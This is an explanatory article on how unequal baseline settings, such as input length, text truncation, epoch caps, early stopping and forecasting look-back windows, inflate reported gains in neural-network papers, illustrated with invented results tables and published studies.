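# Fair baseline tuning in neural-network papers: how input length, epoch caps, early stopping and kernel size distort reported gains

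## How a baseline comparison is run and how its settings can mislead

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simpler model with which researchers compare a new one. Papers that introduce a neural network (a model made of layers of numerical weights, which a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples) usually include a table that lists the scores of the proposed model and the baselines on the same benchmark. A benchmark consists of a public dataset and a measure of success, such as accuracy, the percentage of examples a model labels correctly. The proposed model tends to have the highest score, and its lead over a baseline is the reported gain.

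That gain may not come entirely from the new design, because a score also depends on other factors. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of the architecture A, which is the arrangement of the network's layers, the training settings T, and the measurement noise N. A paper's argument usually concerns A. If the proposed model also trained for longer than the baseline, or received more of each input, then T differs between the two models too, and the difference in their scores doesn't show how much of the gain comes from A. For this reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control. A weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, and a good method can look weak if the baseline is unfair.

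### One results table from start to finish

Suppose a team has designed a neural network that sorts news articles by topic and wants to show that it beats an older network at the same task.

The team first chooses its baselines. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked authors at the two conferences how they run their experiments, and Varoquaux's summary of the answers reports that the typical number of baselines is around four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a varied set, from hand-written rules through simple learned models to strong current methods.

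Each baseline then needs a score, which the team can copy from an earlier paper or produce by rerunning the model. Copying requires no training, but published scores for the same model vary a good deal. Wightman and colleagues found published accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015 that became a standard baseline, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. They reached 80.4% with the same network by improving how it was trained. Two papers could therefore both quote the literature correctly and report gains for the same new model that differ by 4.3 percentage points.

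Papers often report old, low baseline figures. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from graphs (data about items and the links between them). In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score already published elsewhere for the same method. A paper with a large table can easily meet that criterion, and Ritzert acknowledges that the pipeline may sometimes merge results from incompatible evaluation protocols. In 38.5% of cases, the better published score closed at least half the gap between the reported figure and the best known result on that dataset.

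Authors do not always disclose that they copied baseline results from earlier work. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on the SMOTE method for datasets with a rare class, describes a paper whose baseline results match an earlier paper's value for value on all nine shared datasets. The later paper acknowledges the shared datasets but not the copied results, so a reader cannot tell whether the models ran under the same conditions. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) advises caution with any argument of the form "earlier work reached 94%, ours reaches 95%", because the two figures may come from different partitions of the data or from models that were tuned to different degrees.

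If the team instead reruns the older network, it has to choose that network's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Another is the input length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) or time steps that the model receives for each example. If an article is longer than this, the software cuts off the rest, which is called truncation. In forecasting, where the input is a series of past time steps, the input length is usually called the look-back window. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input, also have a kernel size, the number of neighbouring positions that one filter covers. The kernel size and the number of layers help determine the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one output unit. In the invented case, the older network's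 code comes with an input length of 256 tokens, and the team leaves it there although its own model receives 1,024.

To choose settings properly, researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, compare candidate settings on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final score. Search effort is the number of configurations they try for a model and the range those configurations cover. Choosing settings by test score inflates the result, because the configuration that scores best out of many does so partly by luck on the test examples.

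In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that tuning on the test set changed rankings more when only one network was tuned that way than when all were. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight networks on each of five benchmarks, and picked the best configuration once by validation score and once by test score. When only one network was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 network-and-benchmark pairs moved up the ranking. When every network was, only 2 of the 40 changed rank. The search was random and covered 30 configurations per run, and they warn that a more sophisticated search might inflate scores more.

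An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the epoch cap is the largest number of epochs a run may take. Many teams also use early stopping, which means checking the validation score at intervals and ending the run after a set number of checks without improvement. That number is called the patience. A low cap or a short patience can end a run well before a slow-learning network reaches its best score. In the invented case, the older network's code stops at 10 epochs, while the team allows its own model 50.

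Finally, the team scores both networks on the test set. The scores depend partly on chance, because each training run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both of which are set by a number called the seed. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds and otherwise identical settings, and the accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. Careful authors therefore train each model several times and report the average. The team does this, and its averages are 84.0 for the proposed model and 81.0 for the baseline.

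### Splitting a reported gain

The table supports the statement that one trained model scored 3.0 points above another. It does not establish how much of the lead the new design produced. For that the team needs one more run, with the older network under the proposed model's settings. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

**Reported gain = (proposed model − baseline, both under the proposed model's settings) + (baseline under those settings − baseline under its own settings)**

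The equation always holds, because the middle score enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus. Continuing the invented case:

| Run (invented figures) | Input length | Epoch cap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed model | 1,024 tokens | 50 | 84.0 |
| Baseline, as reported | 256 tokens | 10 | 81.0 |
| Baseline, with the proposed model's input length and epochs | 1,024 tokens | 50 | 83.2 |

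The method accounts for 84.0 − 83.2 = 0.8 points of the reported improvement, and the settings account for 83.2 − 81.0 = 2.2. Giving the old network longer articles and more training time would have produced more than two thirds of the improvement.

The 2.2 points can be split between input length and epochs only if the team runs the baseline with each change alone, and even then the two shares may not add up to 2.2. The settings term can also be negative, because a baseline may do worse under settings that suit another model. The reported gain then understates the lead under shared settings. The 0.8 points may also be noise. On RTE, a small language benchmark, Fregonara and colleagues found that one network's accuracy typically varied by around two points (one standard deviation) from run to run when they changed the data split along with the seed.

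*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) measured the gains from training and architecture separately, because researchers sometimes compared new architectures with modern training against older ones with dated training. ResNet-200, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, started at 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Newer training methods raised it to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then brought it to 83.4%. Training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, or 3.2 of 4.4 points. The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes were added. For example, raising the number of epochs from 90 to 350 at first lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network began to memorise its training images. The longer schedule helped only in combination with techniques that counter memorisation.

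### How careful authors produce a misleading table

Before either ResNet study, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made the same complaint in a well-known paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They listed four bad habits of the field, one of which was failing to identify the sources of empirical gains. They wrote that researchers emphasise unnecessary changes to a network's architecture when the gains come from hyperparameter tuning. Their main example was a 2018 study by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom of language models, which predict the next word of a text. A series of papers had credited improvements to intricate new architectures. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally thoroughly, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best.

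Lipton and Steinhardt speculated that these habits came partly from reviewers' taste for technical novelty and a shortage of experienced reviewers in a fast-growing field. They cited their own papers as examples of some of the habits. Early readers objected that a faster, noisier literature might make more progress than a careful one. The landmark ImageNet paper, for example, combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but given the resources the experiments required, waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that in many cases the extra work takes only a few days.

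Honest teams can produce the 3.0-point table through ordinary work. They spend months improving their own model, and each small fix after a disappointing run is a step in a hyperparameter search, even if nobody records it as one. The baseline gets nothing comparable. In Varoquaux's summary of the conference survey, almost half of the papers that tuned hyperparameters did so by hand, and the typical search took fewer than 50 training runs. Most respondents also said they had tuned their baselines, which suggests that most baselines get some tuning, but an author could say this after three quick trials.

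Teams also inherit an older model's default settings, which its developers chose for their own data and hardware. Using these defaults can look like respect for the original work. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a way to train image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered inputs, used the original papers' hyperparameters for established datasets. Its team spent at least as much time searching for settings for many of the baselines as for its own model. That is a high standard of effort, but time is a loose measure, since a team that knows its own model well will find good settings for it faster.

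Limited computing power also restricts baseline tuning. Wightman and colleagues write that finding the best training procedure for every architecture would be ideal but is not realistic. Their longest ResNet-50 procedure took 110 hours on four GPUs. Trying 30 configurations of that length for one baseline would occupy the same machine for about four and a half months.

Plain mistakes can also distort a comparison. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports an audit of its own comparison of tools that build machine-learning models automatically. Two defects were already known when the audit found a third, "the one we would most easily have published without noticing". The files held a later, partial rerun beside the original results, and nothing marked which replaced which. Merging the two gave the paper's own tool a headline win rate of 61.2%, but the one consistent set of runs gave 57.1%. Mistakes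 like this survive more easily when they favor the proposed model, because researchers look for a bug when their own model scores badly but are less likely to question a low baseline score.

### Two meanings of a fair comparison

Researchers may mean different things by a fair comparison. One meaning is that every model uses identical settings, such as input length, learning rate and epoch cap. The other is that every model gets the same chance to find the settings that suit it best. A matched comparison, in the second sense, gives all models the same candidate settings, training limits, stopping rule and search effort, and lets the chosen values differ.

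Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, explains why comparing models at identical settings can be unfair. To learn whether a deeper network is better, an experimenter has to tune the learning rate separately for each depth, because the best rate generally depends on the architecture. The guide calls settings that must be tuned this way nuisance hyperparameters. An experimenter may fix some settings to save computing time, but the conclusion may then not hold at other values.

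The split of a reported gain above uses identical settings for both networks, so the 0.8 points in the invented example measure the gain only under that condition. If a separate search for the older network found a third configuration that reached 83.8, the gain with both networks tuned would be 0.2 points.

Real comparisons show the two meanings coming apart. *ResNet strikes back* sets ResNet-50 against DeiT-S, a network of about the same size with a different design, the transformer. Wightman and colleagues worked out the best 300-epoch training recipe they could for each network and then trained both networks with both recipes. The ImageNet accuracies were:

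| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are trained with identical settings, ResNet-50 wins by 0.3 points under one recipe and DeiT-S wins by 1.2 points under the other. When each network is trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S wins by 0.5 points. Forecasting researchers also face the problem that shared settings can affect the result when they debate whether all models should use one fixed look-back window.

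Tuning each method separately does not always overturn a paper's main claim. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (2026) ranked eleven activation functions (the simple non-linear formulas a network applies between its layers) under one common configuration, then again after trying the same 15 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each. Several functions changed places, but the proposed one kept the highest mean accuracy for most pairs of network and dataset.

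## Text truncation: when models read different amounts of a document

In the invented comparison above, the older network received the first 256 tokens of each news article and the proposed model received 1,024. Similar differences occur in published comparisons of text classifiers, which assign labels to documents. One model reads most of each document and its baseline reads only the opening, but the results table gives just one score per model.

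### What a 512-token limit removes

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and close relatives such as RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. Their developers trained them on passages of up to that length, partly because the models compare every token with every other token, so an input eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons. Later generative models accept 100,000 tokens or more, but researchers still use BERT-type models as baselines because they take little computation to fine-tune, meaning to train further on a labelled dataset.

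Researchers usually truncate long documents to the first 512 tokens. If the evidence for a label was in the discarded part, the model has to predict the label without it. Truncation also affects training, because some training documents then have labels that nothing in the remaining text supports.

How much this lowers a reported score depends on how many documents are too long. Suppose a share p of the test documents exceeds the limit, and truncation lowers accuracy on those documents by d points. Accuracy on the whole test set is a weighted average:

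**Headline accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on short documents + p × accuracy on long documents**

If a fraction p of documents is too long for a model's input limit, and truncation lowers the score on those documents by d points on average, the overall score falls by p × d points. For example, if 40% of documents are too long and the average loss on them is 5 points, the overall score falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. A proposed model that reads every document in full could therefore beat a truncated baseline by 2 points without having a better design.

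A small overall drop in score can also hide a large drop on long documents. If only 15% of documents exceed the limit, a 1-point drop overall means a drop of almost 7 points on those documents.

The formula assumes that truncating long documents does not change the scores on short ones. This may not hold, because the model trains on both. The formula is also only approximate for F1, the usual measure when a document can have several labels. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Micro-F1 pools all label decisions before calculating F1, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

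### Measured losses

In an early test of input length, *DocBERT* (Adhikari, Ram and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on several document collections and varied the maximum length on two of them. Lowering the limit reduced scores only slightly on Reuters newswire stories, which average 144 words, but accuracy fell steeply on IMDB film reviews, which average 394. With 512 tokens, BERT beat a much smaller LSTM network on the IMDB validation set by 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the size of BERT, but with 256 tokens it did worse than the LSTM. The input length therefore determined which model ranked higher. Adhikari and colleagues concluded that any truncation hurts performance, but their longest setting was 512 tokens, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy BERT lost when reviews were cut at that length.

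Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, compared models limited to 512 tokens with models that read up to 4,096. One of the long-input models was Longformer, which saves computation by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours. They also tried choosing the 512 tokens from the start of the document, at random, or by highest TF-IDF score. TF-IDF gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one document and rare in the others.

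| Dataset | Average test length (tokens) | First 512 | Random 512 | Top TF-IDF 512 | Longformer, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (hospital discharge summaries) | 2,737 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 68.2 |
| ECtHR (European human-rights cases) | 2,532 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Hyperpartisan (news articles) | 845 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 97.9 |
| 20 News (newsgroup posts) | 551 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

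The figures are micro-F1 for the first two datasets and accuracy for the others. On MIMIC-III, where the task is to assign diagnosis and procedure codes, Longformer leads the best truncated model by 12.1 points. Part of that lead comes from a component that lets the model weigh different passages for each code, which added 1.1 points in a separate test. Most of the remaining 11 points probably come from the longer input.

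The choice of tokens can matter as much as their number. On the human-rights cases, random tokens scored 5.5 points higher than the opening 512, and Longformer scored only 2.0 points higher than random tokens. On the discharge summaries, random tokens were the worst choice. On the newsgroup posts, the opening 512 tokens did almost as well as the full text. Hyperpartisan has only 65 test documents, so one document changes the score by 1.5 points, and Dai and colleagues advise against drawing practical conclusions from it.

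Park, Vyas and Shah (2022), in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, tested ways for BERT to read more of a document with relatively little extra computation. One runs BERT on the first 512 tokens and again on up to 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences, then combines the two results. Another uses TextRank, an algorithm that ranks sentences by importance, to choose the extra sentences. Each took roughly twice as long to train as BERT alone, whereas Longformer took about 12 times as long.

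On a dataset of paired book summaries, where 75.5% of the texts exceed BERT's input limit, plain BERT scored 52.2, BERT with random sentences 56.6 and Longformer 57.8. Adding random sentences therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between BERT and Longformer. BERT with random sentences also beat CogLTX, a more elaborate system for selecting key sentences, on five of the six datasets. A paper that compares a long-input model only with truncated BERT can thus make the new design look much more useful than it would in a comparison with BERT plus random sentences.

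Park and colleagues also scored the long documents separately, so their results can be used to check the p × d formula. They took a collection of EU laws, in which the most informative sections come first, and reversed the order of the sections. BERT's overall score fell 2.6 points, from 73.1 to 70.5. On the laws longer than 512 tokens, which make up 51.3% of the collection, it fell 3.9 points. The formula predicts an overall loss of 0.513 × 3.9 = 2.0 points, which is close to the observed 2.6 for a measure that is not a simple average.

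The same calculation casts doubt on another of Park and colleagues' results. On the EU laws in their normal order, Longformer scored 18.6 points below BERT overall and 22.1 points below it on the long documents. The long documents account for about 11 of the 18.6 points, so Longformer must also have done much worse than BERT on laws short enough for BERT to read in full. Input length cannot explain that gap, but poor tuning might. Longformer had done badly at the learning rates used for the other models, and Park and colleagues trained it at a rate at least 100 times higher.

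### Documents whose topic is clear early

Truncation has little effect on performance when the opening of a document is enough to identify its label. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, trained Longformer to sort speeches, laws and news reports in five languages by policy topic, such as health or education. They trained it with limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and the weighted F1 was 0.76 each time.

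All 40,000 test documents had at least 512 tokens, so short texts cannot explain the result at that limit. Sebők and colleagues suggest that the first 512 tokens often reveal the topic. Length matters only at the upper end of the experiment. About 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the highest limit already covered most of them in full.

*Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (Mutasodirin and Prasojo, 2024) compared ways of cutting Indonesian news articles to 70 tokens. The articles were 210 to 460 tokens long, short enough for the model to read whole. The full articles gave a macro-F1 of 0.786, the first 70 tokens 0.778 and the last 70 tokens 0.737. News writers tend to put the main point first, so a model can read only the start of an article and lose less than 0.01 in macro-F1.

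The discharge summaries in MIMIC-III carry about six codes each on average, and the evidence for them may be spread over several pages. A policy text in the study by Sebők and colleagues has one topic, which its opening paragraphs will often state. A team therefore cannot estimate how much truncation lowers scores on one dataset from its effect on another, even if the documents are of similar length.

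### When reading more is the whole advantage

A simple model can beat BERT by reading the whole document. A linear classifier on TF-IDF scores ignores word order, gives every word a weight for each label, and has no length limit. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, compared such a classifier with BERT on six legal classification tasks. They tuned BERT but at first limited it to 512 tokens. For the three tasks with the longest documents, they also ran a version that splits a document into up to 64 segments of 128 tokens, applies BERT to each and combines the results, covering up to 8,192 tokens in total.

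| Task | Average words | Linear, full text | BERT, first 512 tokens | BERT, up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A), articles violated | 1,662 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| ECtHR (B), articles allegedly violated | 1,662 | 72.8 | 69.8 | 78.8 |
| SCOTUS, US Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 78.1 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| EUR-LEX, EU laws | 1,204 | 72.0 | 70.8 | – |
| LEDGAR, contract clauses | 113 | 86.4 | 87.0 | – |
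| UNFAIR-ToS, terms of service | 33 | 94.9 | 95.4 | – |

Measured by micro-F1, the linear classifier beats truncated BERT on all four tasks with long documents and loses slightly on the two with short ones. When BERT reads more of the human-rights cases, it gains 8.3 and 9.0 points and beats the linear classifier by about 6. A paper that compared a new linear method with BERT at default settings would have reported a gain that depended on BERT's input length. BERT still trails on the Supreme Court opinions, many of which are probably too long even for the segmented version.

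The two models also trained on different amounts of data. Lin and colleagues trained the linear classifier on the training and validation data together, but for BERT they used the validation data only to choose settings. When they retrained BERT on both, its score on the EU laws rose from 70.8 to 75.6, above the linear classifier's 72.0. On the other three long-document tasks, the truncated BERT still scored below the linear classifier.

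The linear classifier's performance also depends on the task. On the IMDB reviews, Adhikari and colleagues found that a linear classifier given every word reached 42.4% accuracy, against 54.2% for the smaller BERT at 512 tokens. Word weights alone may not be enough to distinguish ten grades of film review. The linear classifier is still a useful check because it trains quickly, taking under 30 seconds on the human-rights cases. If BERT cannot beat it on long documents, BERT's input length is one of the first settings to examine.

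### A 2026 paper with truncated baselines

Some recent papers still truncate their baselines' input at 512 tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) proposes labeling documents without task-specific training, by asking an existing language model whether each possible label applies and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Kumar tests the method on six datasets, two of which consist of EU laws and human-rights cases. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for 2 epochs, and T5, fine-tuned for 3, serve as baselines and read at most 512 tokens.

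The proposed method is limited almost as much, since it reads only the first 600 tokens of each document. The two limits are not directly comparable because the models use different tokenisers, but the extra 88 or so tokens are unlikely to explain much of any difference.

Kumar lists the baselines' settings in the appendix and notes that the 512-token limit matters most on the two legal datasets. Kumar also explains that training was short because more than 2 epochs did not improve validation scores in pilot runs, and that T5 received a third epoch because it learned more slowly.

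Kumar's figure of about 30% for the share of human-rights cases longer than 600 tokens looks doubtful. Dai and colleagues measured an average of 2,532 tokens in their test set of such cases. If 70% of cases had 600 tokens or fewer, the rest would have to average at least 7,000 to produce that average. Kumar also writes that keeping the start of a case preserves its summary, but in Dai and colleagues' experiment, keeping random tokens scored 5.5 points higher than keeping the start.

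The larger problem is that Kumar presents the fine-tuned models as upper bounds, scores that a method without training should not expect to beat. An upper bound that is too low makes the proposed method look closer to the best achievable result. On the EU laws, Kumar's BERT has a micro-F1 of 24.0, while Lin and colleagues' BERT reached 70.8 with the same 100 labels and the same 512-token limit. The scores are not exactly comparable, because Lin and colleagues' model could train for up to 15 epochs at a higher learning rate and Kumar scored only 800 test documents. But truncation cannot account for the 47-point gap, since both models truncate. SetFit, a method trained on a handful of examples per label, scored 39.7 in Kumar's own table, which also suggests that 24.0 is too low to be an upper bound.

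The proposed method scored 11.9 on the EU laws, half of Kumar's BERT score and a sixth of Lin and colleagues'. BERT also does badly on macro-F1 where length cannot matter, scoring 7.1 on short Reddit comments against 22.4 for the proposed method. Two epochs may be too few to learn rare labels.

Truncation probably lowers the upper bound on the human-rights cases. Kumar's BERT scored 63.9 there, close to the 61.9 that Lin and colleagues got with 512 tokens and well below the 70.2 they got with up to 8,192. The proposed method scored 48.8, so a stronger BERT would widen a gap the paper already reports.

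### Separating length from design

Two additions to a results table show how much of a lead comes from length. The authors can score short and long documents separately, and they can include a version of the proposed model that reads no more than the baseline does. In this invented example, 40% of the test documents exceed 512 tokens:

| Run (invented figures) | Short documents | Long documents | All documents |
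|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 512 tokens | 86.0 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| Proposed model, 512 tokens | 86.0 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| Proposed model, 4,096 tokens | 86.0 | 84.0 | 85.2 |

The proposed model leads the baseline by 2.0 points overall, but by 0.2 when both receive the same input. The other 1.8 points come from its longer input. For the same-input comparison, the proposed model has to train on truncated documents too, because a model trained on full documents and tested on truncated ones would be at a disadvantage that the baseline does not have.

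Comparing scores by document length can also show that a gain credited to longer input has another cause. In *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, Chakravarty (2025) trained the language model DeBERTaV3 to grade student essays from eight assignments, once with a 512-token limit and once without. Average agreement with human graders rose from 0.705 to 0.755, where 1 is perfect, and Chakravarty attributed the improvement to reading the whole essay. But scores also rose by 0.023 and 0.026 on two assignments whose longest essays had fewer than 470 tokens. On a third, the score rose by 0.094, although its longest essay exceeded the limit by only 36 tokens. The model learned from all eight assignments together, so longer essays from other assignments may have helped it, or the difference may be partly chance.

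When Sebők and colleagues trained on a mixture of short and long texts, Longformer scored 0.79 reading 2,048 tokens, and the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored 0.76 reading 512. The 3-point gap could come from input length or from the model. Training a 512-token Longformer on the same mixture would have shown which, but they ran that version only in another experiment, which used only long training texts. There they found no difference between Longformer at 512 and at 2,048 tokens. A larger XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.83 while reading only 512 tokens.

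Scores on long documents alone can be noisy when the test set has few long documents. About half of the 65 test articles in Hyperpartisan exceed 512 tokens, so one article changes the long-document score by roughly 3 points.

If a paper claims that its model can handle long documents, a lead that comes from reading more text is a real advantage. Fair baselines, such as BERT with a second passage of random sentences, BERT applied to segments, or a linear classifier on the full text, also read more of the document.

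## Look-back length in time-series forecasting

A time series may go back for years, so researchers have to decide how many past steps a forecasting model receives. Papers usually write this number, the look-back window, as L. Published experiments have used values from 24 to 3,600 steps, and models in the same results table have sometimes had different values.

### The benchmark set-up

A forecasting benchmark is a long table of measurements taken at regular intervals. Each column, or channel, is one series, such as the electricity use of one customer. The model uses the last L values of every channel to predict the next H values, where H is the horizon. Researchers create examples by sliding a frame of L + H steps along the table one step at a time. They split the data in time order, typically using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing.

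Nearly all papers on long-horizon forecasting use the same few datasets. They differ in how often someone took a measurement, so the same L covers very different stretches of time:

| Dataset | Channels | Time step | 96 steps cover | 720 steps cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 (electricity transformers) | 7 | 1 hour | 4 days | 30 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 (the same transformers) | 7 | 15 minutes | 1 day | 7.5 days |
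| Weather (measurements in Germany) | 21 | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 5 days |
| Electricity (customers' consumption) | 321 | 1 hour | 4 days | 30 days |
| Traffic (San Francisco freeway sensors) | 862 | 1 hour | 4 days | 30 days |

The usual score is the mean squared error, or MSE:

**MSE = average of (forecast − actual value)² over all channels, all H steps and all test windows**

Most papers report mean squared error, where lower is better, for horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or as the average of the four. Before training, researchers rescale every channel by the mean and standard deviation of its training data, so a model that always predicted the training mean would score about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

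### What a four-day window leaves out

Road traffic follows a daily cycle of 24 hours and a weekly cycle of 168. Suppose a model forecasts the next day's traffic from the last 96 hourly values. If the window ends at the end of Thursday, it contains Monday to Thursday, and the next day is a Friday. If it ends a day later, it contains Tuesday to Friday, and the next day is a Saturday. Both windows contain four working days and look much the same, but the correct forecasts are very different. A model given only these values can do little better than predict a mixture of the two. With a look-back length of L = 168 or more, the window also contains the previous Saturday.

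Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, measured the effect with PatchTST, a transformer that groups neighbouring time steps into patches and processes each channel separately. These are its errors on Traffic at a horizon of 96:

| L | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.766 | 0.671 | 0.477 | 0.401 | 0.367 | 0.365 |

Lengthening the input from 96 to 192 steps, enough to cover a whole week, lowered the error by 16%, while going from 336 to 720 steps barely changed it.

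A longer window may help even when a series has no long cycle. Many forecasters apply one shared function to every channel, so a single set of weights has to handle hundreds of different series. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) argues that such a model must identify the series as well as forecast it. One of its experiments uses artificial series in which each value depends on the previous two, so a model for a single series needs only two past values once it has learned the right weights. Separate models trained on 300 values of each series came close to the lowest possible error, and 300 was also the longest window for the shared models. A window of that length thus holds enough information to identify the series, but a shared model has to extract it again for every forecast. The best L may therefore depend on how a model shares its weights as well as on the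 data.

### How much the window changes a score

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, November 2026) audited sixteen official code repositories for forecasting models. As part of the audit, it averaged the results that CycleNet's developers had released for five seeds at several look-back windows. CycleNet learns a repeating cycle for each channel, subtracts it, and forecasts what remains with a linear layer.

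The last column of the table below shows the gap between the best and worst of six models at L = 720, as a scale for judging these changes. The six are PhaseFormer, a small transformer-like model, and five competitors, all run in the paper that introduced PhaseFormer.

| Dataset | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 | Largest difference between windows | Gap between six models at L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
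| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 0.080 | 0.032 |

On Traffic, changing the look-back window lowers CycleNet's error from 0.486 to 0.406, a difference two and a half times the spread among the six competing models (0.386 to 0.418). Ait Yahia and colleagues write that the window's effect is often larger than the gap between models, and the other datasets support a weaker version of that claim. The window matters somewhat more than the model on ETTm1, about as much on Electricity and Weather, and much less on ETTh1.

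A longer look-back window can increase forecast error. On ETTh1, CycleNet does best at L = 336 and loses most of the gain at L = 720. PatchTST also has its lowest average error at 336, with 0.417 compared with 0.451 at 96 and 0.423 at 720. ETTh1 has only seven channels and twelve months of training data, and a longer window gives a model more weights to fit. A plain linear forecaster that predicts 96 steps has 9,312 weights at L = 96 and 69,216 at L = 720.

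The audit's look-back table also covers SparseTSF, a linear model with fewer than a thousand weights. Its error on Traffic falls from 0.635 at L = 96 to 0.467 at 192 and 0.405 at 720, so nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from the first increase, which extends the window past a full week. On ETTh1 its best window is 720. Each model's results can be compared across windows, but SparseTSF's cannot be compared with CycleNet's because the two were tested under different protocols. The older protocol, used for SparseTSF, had a fault that left out some of the test data.

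### From 96 to 336 and back

The early transformers for long-horizon forecasting, including Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, had a default look-back window of 96 time steps. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that one-layer linear models beat the existing transformers on all nine datasets they tried, often by a large margin. The best known of these linear models, DLinear, had a default window of 336 time steps, 3.5 times as long as the transformers'.

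Nie and colleagues attribute the difference in default window length to the transformers overfitting easily with long windows, while DLinear tended to underfit. Because copying the published scores could underestimate the baselines, they reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six windows from 24 to 720 steps and kept the best result for each dataset and horizon.

In the rerun, the older transformers gained nothing from a longer window in most cases. On Traffic at a horizon of 96, FEDformer's best error across the six windows was 0.576, against 0.410 for DLinear. FEDformer beat DLinear in only 3 of the 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, two of them on ETTh2. The unequal windows were a flaw in the evidence against these transformers, but correcting it barely changed the ranking.

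PatchTST benefited from a longer look-back window, and its published intermediate results separate this gain from the gain due to patching. On Traffic at a horizon of 96, a version without patches had an error of 0.518 with 96 input steps and 0.397 with 336. Adding patches at 336 steps lowered the error to 0.367. The longer window accounts for 0.121 of the total improvement of 0.151, or 80%, and patching for 0.030. Patching also cut the training time on Traffic from 10,040 seconds to 464, which makes long windows practical for a transformer.

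Short windows then became common again. According to *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025), iTransformer, a later transformer that compares whole channels with one another, popularised a fixed window of 96 steps for every model. Papers that followed this convention often ran PatchTST at 96 steps too. On Traffic, PatchTST's error averaged over the four horizons is 0.488 at 96 steps and 0.396 at 336. A new model with an error of 0.450 would therefore beat PatchTST by 8% in a table that uses 96 steps. Its error would be about 14% higher than PatchTST's at 336 steps, the window PatchTST's developers recommend.

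Some papers use a longer window only for their own model. Abdelmalak and colleagues describe a 2025 method, IRPA, that was tested with windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps while every baseline stayed at 96. That comparison is unfair in both senses set out earlier, because the baselines were neither given the same window nor tuned to find a better one.

### Which score decides the best window

When a researcher tries several look-back windows for a baseline and reports the best one, the score is sound only if they chose the window by validation error, because choosing it by test error is tuning on the test set.

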